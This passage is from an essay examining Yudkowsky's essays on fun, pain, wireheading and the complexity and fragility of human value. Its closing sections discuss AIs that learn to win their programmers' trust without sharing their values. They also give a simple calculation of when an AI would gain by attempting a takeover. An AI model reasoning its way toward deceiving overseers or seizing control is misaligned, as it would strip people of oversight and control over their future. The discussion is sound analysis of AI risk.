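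Yudkowsky thinks Pearce is "very probably right" that abolition is feasible, but he is less sure that we want it. He doesn't want to leave things as they are either, since nobody designed this world and it would be a strange coincidence if it contained exactly the right amount of pain. He proposes a "path of courage", which would get rid of the pain that grinds down and destroys a mind, and make people stronger so that the rest is less frightening. People would still feel pain when they put a finger in the fire and remorse when they hurt a friend. There would be "broken legs, or even broken hearts, but no broken people". In "31 Laws of Fun" he adds that mistakes should have proportionate penalties. Touching a hot stove might give you a blister, but looking away for two seconds should not put you in a wheelchair for life.

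Grief is the strongest argument for this path. In Pearce's world, a mother whose child died would wish that the child had lived, and would be somewhat less blissful. Many people would find this horrifying, because they think that loving someone includes being hurt by their loss. One commenter added that people who could no longer cry could not sympathise with the tears of others, including those in old stories. Yudkowsky likes the thought that people on the path of courage could still read our stories.

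Yudkowsky is also cautious about deleting large parts of human nature, because he does not know how many can go before the rest collapses into something simpler. Joe Carlsmith's *On green* (2024), which links to "Serious Stories", raises a related worry that people who can control everything may lose the joy of meeting what they do not control. But Carlsmith is sceptical of anyone who concludes from this that utopia would not be far better than the present. He also discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that we have some reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with better ones. Cohen did not think this applied to bad things, so his view supports keeping heartbreak only if heartbreak is valuable, which Pearce denies.

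Yudkowsky does not say where destructive pain begins. A commenter raised a more serious difficulty by asking what people on this path would do after breaking a leg. If they keep solving their problems, they will work out how to avoid the next break, and eventually no one will break a leg. To keep some pain, they would have to deliberately stop solving problems.

### How much does suffering count?

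The choice also depends on how much suffering matters compared with happiness. Pearce is a negative utilitarian, so he gives reducing suffering priority over increasing happiness. According to HedWeb, when someone asked him whether he would accept a very mild itch in exchange for the most intense bliss, he replied that he did not have a good answer.

A commenter under "Serious Stories" showed that even being unsure about this causes trouble. Suppose you think it 50% likely that great suffering and great happiness matter equally, and 50% likely that suffering matters 100 times as much. If a unit of happiness counts as 1, the expected weight of a unit of suffering is

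0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.5.

You could just as well count a unit of suffering as 1. Then the expected weight of happiness is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505,

and suffering matters only 1/0.505, or about 1.98, times as much. The two methods can recommend opposite actions. If you can either prevent one unit of suffering or create ten units of happiness, the first method compares 50.5 with 10 and tells you to prevent the suffering. The second compares 1 with 5.05 and tells you to create the happiness.

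The arithmetic is correct both times, but under the first method "100 times as much" means that suffering is worse than you thought, while under the second it means that happiness is worth less. You need some way to compare the two moral views before you can use your 50% credences to decide what to do.

### "I don't know"

The path of courage appeals to Yudkowsky, but he distrusts his preference because he has not lived both ways. He may be afraid of a painless world, which he admits would be an ironic reason to choose courage. He may also favour the path because it looks like the smaller change, and what looks small depends on where you start. Children who had never known cancer or slavery would not feel that the world had already changed enough. They might look at heartbreak as we look at those evils, and remove it. The path of courage could then be a slow route to Pearce's world. Yudkowsky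 asks whether there would be any point in delaying the last step, and answers "I don't know."

Yudkowsky is more definite about fiction. In "31 Laws of Fun" he sets aside the real-world merits of the two proposals and says only that stories cannot eliminate pain entirely. This is a much weaker claim than his original argument. It concerns what present-day readers can enjoy, and Pearce could accept it without changing his plans.

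A few weeks after "Serious Stories", Yudkowsky wrote such a story. In *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children, who are conscious and die in agony. The Superhappies have abolished their own bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble, and want to do the same for humanity. The humans have ended ageing and most other great evils but have kept ordinary pain, so they are already some way along the path of courage.

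Akon, the human leader, argues that the Superhappies must value some pain too, since they suffer when others do. Their spokeswoman replies that they have a general ability to share feelings and never bothered to exclude pain. If they met a species they could not cure, they would replace their sympathetic pain with an urge to help. She adds that human children have no theories about the meaning of pain and only call for it to stop. Akon has no good answer, and afterwards wonders why his own society only partly numbs a child's broken finger.

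Yudkowsky wrote two endings for *Three Worlds Collide*. In the "Normal Ending", humanity accepts the aliens' terms, though many people kill themselves first, and in the last line Akon lives happily ever after. In the "True Ending", the crew blow up a star to cut the aliens off from Earth, which kills billions of people. According to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, one of the most common reactions is that the "Normal Ending" is better.

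That reaction does not show support for abolishing pain. The aliens' terms also require humans to have many more babies and eat most of them before they become conscious, and humanity cannot safely refuse. Readers may dislike the "Normal Ending" for those reasons, or prefer it only because the other ending kills so many people. One reader of *Three Worlds Decide*, the chapter with the offer, wondered whether the Superhappies might settle for something less than removing all pain, which would have been closer to the choice in "Serious Stories".

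## What do the essays show about wireheading and the complexity of value?

Near the end of "High Challenge", Yudkowsky asks why people in a good future should try to do things when they could passively enjoy themselves. He isn't sure that a purely passive mind is possible, because even when you lie in bed without trying to think, your thoughts come from parts of the brain that evolved to solve problems. He wonders how much of the brain you could remove, apart from the pleasure centres, and still feel pleasure, but he doesn't pursue the question. He answers that he would not want to become a "happy blob".

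The essays do not prove that a blissful, passive life is worthless. Yudkowsky admits that "it's human nature" is not a justification. He distinguishes human nature, which is what we are, from "humane nature", which is what we wish we were, and appeals only to the second.

A commenter suggested that people who spent even a short time as "orgasmium", matter that does nothing but feel pleasure, would never want it to stop. Another replied that people with jelly for brains wouldn't object either. The second commenter is right that a wirehead's approval proves little, since the wire would also produce the approval. But unlike jelly, which feels nothing, a wirehead feels wonderful, and the two commenters disagree about whether that is enough.

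### The pill and the machine

Yudkowsky had refused artificial happiness before, in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. The futurist Greg Stock told him that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery and would be more fun than science. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would make sure never to take them. He accepts that happiness plays a part in most decisions, but to reduce all value to happiness, you would have to show that people want nothing else for its own sake. He also sees no value in a screensaver that draws beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody will ever see them. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and somebody enjoys it.

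The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, and you would not remember plugging in. If only pleasure makes a life go well, you should plug in for life. Most people say they would not. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 77% of the philosophers surveyed in 2020 would stay out and 13% would enter. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's question to 79 students, and 66 (84%) chose reality.

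De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suspected that these people might just be showing status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. He told students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along, and asked if they wanted to leave. 87% chose to stay when their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when they would be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose to leave when the question said nothing about their real life.

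These results weaken Nozick's argument, but less than people sometimes suppose. Only about 24 students answered each version. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites the 13% who chose to leave in one version as evidence of status quo bias, without mentioning that leaving meant going to prison. The title of De Brigard's *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) overstates his results, since about half of his students would have left the machine for a reality they knew nothing about.

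Weijers tried to measure status quo bias more carefully. In his final version, you advise a stranger who has already spent half his life in a machine and had most of his best experiences there. About 55% recommended the machine, while 16% chose it in Nozick's version. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 points of the roughly 40-point rise to removing distractions from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to balancing the status quo. So status quo bias explains about a third of the rise, or more if choosing for a stranger also makes people less attached to their present lives.

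Much of the remaining resistance seems to be about other people. When Weijers asked 140 Americans online about a machine for themselves, 42% accepted. When he told another group that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68% did. A hedonist may see loyalty to real friends as irrelevant to what is best for you. Yudkowsky counts it as part of what is best, because he says in "High Challenge" that it matters to him whether the person he loves is real or a convincing chatbot.

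In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) asked 81 people to choose between a real life and an equally happy one in an experience machine, and 73 chose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants could not answer "equally good". This matters less than it seems, since only one of the 73 said, when explaining the choice, that it made no difference. The bigger problem is that participants gave up no pleasure by choosing reality, so even someone 99% sure that hedonism is true should choose it, in case hedonism is false. The study shows that people prefer reality when all else is equal, but not how much pleasure they would give up for it.

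None of this directly supports the demand for effort in "High Challenge". A person could live in the real world, among real friends, and never do anything difficult. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that gave pleasure but left people in touch with the world, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. Many people apparently object more to a false world than to unearned pleasure. Inglis studied a case closer to wireheading, a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives constant pleasure but no simulated world. Only 5.3% of her participants, at a Chinese university, thought it a good future to aim for, but some of them may have imagined that it would be boring, which the scenario rules out by definition.

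### The hedonist's reply

A hedonist can accept all these figures and say that people are wrong about what is good for them. Most people want money, but it doesn't follow that money is good in itself. This is a serious reply to Nozick, who infers what makes a life go well from what people want. It has less force against Yudkowsky, whose test is what people want on reflection. But that test also implies that people who still want the machine after reflection should have it.

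Some readers complain that Yudkowsky overlooks such people. One wrote that he tends not to acknowledge that people can value experiences for their own sake, and that he writes as if they must value video games or science rather than the pleasure these bring. The complaint is partly fair. Yudkowsky does say that joy is necessary, but he says little about people for whom it is enough.

The same reader had also planned to tell a friendly AI to remove their boredom, so that it wouldn't have to rearrange the universe to keep them amused. A couple of years later, they wrote that being useful was essential to their enjoyment of life and that the prospect of AI taking over every human skill deeply distressed them. Someone quoted the earlier comments and asked whether the reader still stood by them. Bensinger's warning about the limits of reflection seems to apply here.

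### Three minds with something missing

In "Value is Fragile", the next chapter of the book, Yudkowsky argues that a future not shaped by human values would contain almost nothing of worth. He lists some things most readers would want in a good future, such as enjoyable experiences, discovery and free choice, and says that he explored the details that these short words stand for in his posts on Fun Theory. In "High Challenge", for example, he asks what makes an achievement real. To show that losing one such detail could ruin everything, he imagines three minds that each have nearly all of human value but lack one part.

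One mind has no sense of boredom, so it replays a single excellent experience until the end of time. How bad this is depends on what the repeats are worth. Suppose the first experience is worth v. If every repeat is worth just as much, a billion of them are worth a billion times v, and a hedonist should be delighted. If each is worth 90% of the one before, the total can never exceed

v / (1 − 0.9) = 10v,

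however long the mind continues. If repeats add nothing, the whole future is worth v. A commenter under "High Challenge" recalled that Peer, the carver of table legs in Egan's novel, builds an experience that loops back to its own beginning. He realises that he could run it for ever, or run it once and shut down, and lose nothing. Not everyone would agree with him. Carlsmith reports that some of his friends would be happy with a future of endless repetition, or with experience machines.

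Another mind has all the right feelings, but they aren't about anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. This is Nozick's experience machine on the scale of the universe, and the surveys suggest that people would disagree about how much value is left.

The remaining mind makes real discoveries, but it is not conscious and nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky isn't certain that such a mind is possible. If it is, this is his most convincing example, because hedonists would also call its future worthless.

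### Complexity and fragility

Value is complex if it has many parts that do not reduce to one another, and fragile if losing one of them can destroy nearly all of it. Value can be complex without being fragile. Suppose that a good future contains joy, j, and novelty, n, and that an AI that cares only about joy has 100 units of resources to divide between them. It will choose j = 100 and n = 0. If the value of the future is j + n, this choice still achieves the full 100. If the value is j × n, it is fragile, because the same choice is worth 0, while the best division, 50 and 50, is worth 2,500.

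The kind of mistake also matters. An AI that cares about both but slightly too much about joy might divide the resources 60 to 40, for a result worth 2,400, or 96% of the best possible. Each of Yudkowsky's three minds instead lacks something altogether. Katja Grace made a similar point, which Carlsmith repeats, that these are very specific ways of being slightly different from us.

The usual answer is that two slightly different goals can lead to the same choices in ordinary life but very different ones when a powerful mind pursues them. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a page on a website about the risks of advanced AI, gives the example of freedom. A little more freedom often makes people happier, so someone who wants only happiness may still support it. A very powerful AI with the same goal would get more happiness by filling the universe with brains set to maximum happiness. Carlsmith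 finds this argument worrying but not conclusive, because nobody has said precisely when and why the two goals would lead to different choices.

Yudkowsky's two essays support the claim that value is complex much better than the claim that it is fragile. In "High Challenge", a victory has its full value only if the effort, the result and the runner's experience are all real, so within a single race, losing one part reduces the value of the others. But a future without real races might still have friendship and music. In "Serious Stories", Yudkowsky imagines removing sorrow, a large part of human life, and cannot decide whether the result would be worse. His uncertainty is compatible with "Value is Fragile", where he claims only that some losses would be fatal, but it doesn't support the idea that most would be.

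The argument from complexity of value also supports challenge more strongly than it supports pain. The Arbital page quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, which includes achievement, adventure and novelty, but no kind of sorrow.

### Would any intelligent mind get bored?

If every capable mind needed novelty, this part of human value would be in little danger. The argument is that any agent has to spend some time exploring, since otherwise it will never find better ways to reach its goals. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky replies that an agent can explore without wanting novelty for its own sake. Suppose that a search for better methods costs a paperclip maximizer 1,000 paperclips and has a 1% chance of finding a way to make one more paperclip per hour. The search is worthwhile only if

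0.01 × (hours remaining) > 1,000,

which means more than 100,000 hours. As the chance of finding something better falls, the AI searches less, and in the end it uses the best known method over and over. A person in its position would want a change anyway.

This seems right for an agent with one simple goal and no rivals. A commenter under "Value is Fragile" thought that competing agents would be less likely to produce a dull universe. Yudkowsky gave evolved aliens a medium chance of having something like boredom, and a paperclip maximizer a low one.

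Human boredom is also more complicated than it looks. We don't get bored with breathing or with the laws of physics, but we do get bored with one level of a video game, even if its colours change slightly each time. Aliens who noticed smaller differences could play that level for ever. Yudkowsky suggests that people should seek novelty somewhere between new laws of physics and new colours, in activities that can still teach them something.

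Robin Hanson asked whether this was a human idea of boredom or just Yudkowsky's. He wrote that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. When they do want something new, such as a car every year, they want the status and don't expect to learn anything. Someone replied that these people don't eat the same food every day or watch the same film every time they go to the cinema. This reply shows that few people want exact repetition, but Hanson doubted that they want to learn, and the reply doesn't show that they do.

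### How much people differ

Alicorn, a LessWrong writer, made a broader objection in "Local Ordinances of Fun": she would not want to live under many of Yudkowsky's "31 Laws". She saw no reason why life must keep getting better if it is already wonderful, and she did not want a future designed to be frightening. She hoped to make her own butter one day but was glad she didn't have to whenever she wanted scrambled eggs. She would resent an AI that could help her but held back to preserve the challenge, as she had resented pointless work at school. She did not offer a better list because she doubted any list would suit everybody.

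Alicorn's objection makes human value look even more complex, but it also challenges the claim that value is fragile. If small differences in values lead to worthless futures, then her ideal future might be worthless to Yudkowsky, and his to her. In "An even deeper atheism", Carlsmith argues that anyone who takes fragility far enough will end up trusting nobody else with the future, and perhaps not even themselves if a book changes their mind. He does not accept this conclusion, and thinks that very many people would create a future much better than one full of paperclips. But if differences between people are tolerable, some differences between people and AIs may be too. Defenders of fragility could reply that people will come to agree if they reflect for long enough, but Carlsmith points out that this assumption is convenient and still needs evidence.

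### When an AI already knows what people value

The Arbital page presents complexity of value as a claim about programming. If you had to write an AI's goals in advance, and it could learn nothing more from humans, the goals would need to contain a great deal of information. Suppose you ask such an AI for worthwhile happiness. It suggests filling the universe with tiny programs that receive high rewards. You explain further, and it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. After more explanation, it suggests a person in a simulated world, and you have to start explaining why friends should be real. "High Challenge" would be useful at about this point.

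Language models learn what people value from huge amounts of human text, without anyone having to write it all out for them, and they can explain why many people would refuse Stock's pill. This does not refute the thesis, which concerns only an AI that cannot look at humans any further, and the Arbital page says that an AI would have to learn complex values. But it removes much of the difficulty that made the thesis alarming. Some gaps may remain. For example, in most stories about a race the winner really ran it, so the stories alone may not show a model whether the running mattered.

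Yudkowsky's main reply is that an AI can know what people value without pursuing it. A paperclip maximizer could understand boredom perfectly and use that understanding only to make more paperclips. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky explains why training might produce an AI like this. Failed predictions correct an AI's false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects the wrong goals of an AI that behaves well in every test. An AI that gives good moral answers may only have learned what makes its programmers trust it.

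The distinction is sound, but it shows only that an AI could know human values without sharing them. How often this happens depends on what training does to an AI's goals, and we can't learn that from Yudkowsky's essays on fun. Carlsmith asks us to imagine AIs that try to be helpful, harmless and honest but have slightly wrong ideas of what these words mean. It is much less clear how hard these AIs would have to pursue their goals before the results became terrible than it is for an AI that maximizes paperclips.

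We also can't infer from fragility whether an AI would try to take control. Carlsmith notes that if taking over were very easy, an AI might do it even if a future run by humans gave it 99% of what it wanted. If taking over were risky, how much the AI valued that future would matter more. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0 and a future run by humans at h. It gains by trying only if its chance of success is greater than h. If h is 0.99, it needs more than a 99% chance. If its values are so different from ours that h is 0.01, a 2% chance is enough.
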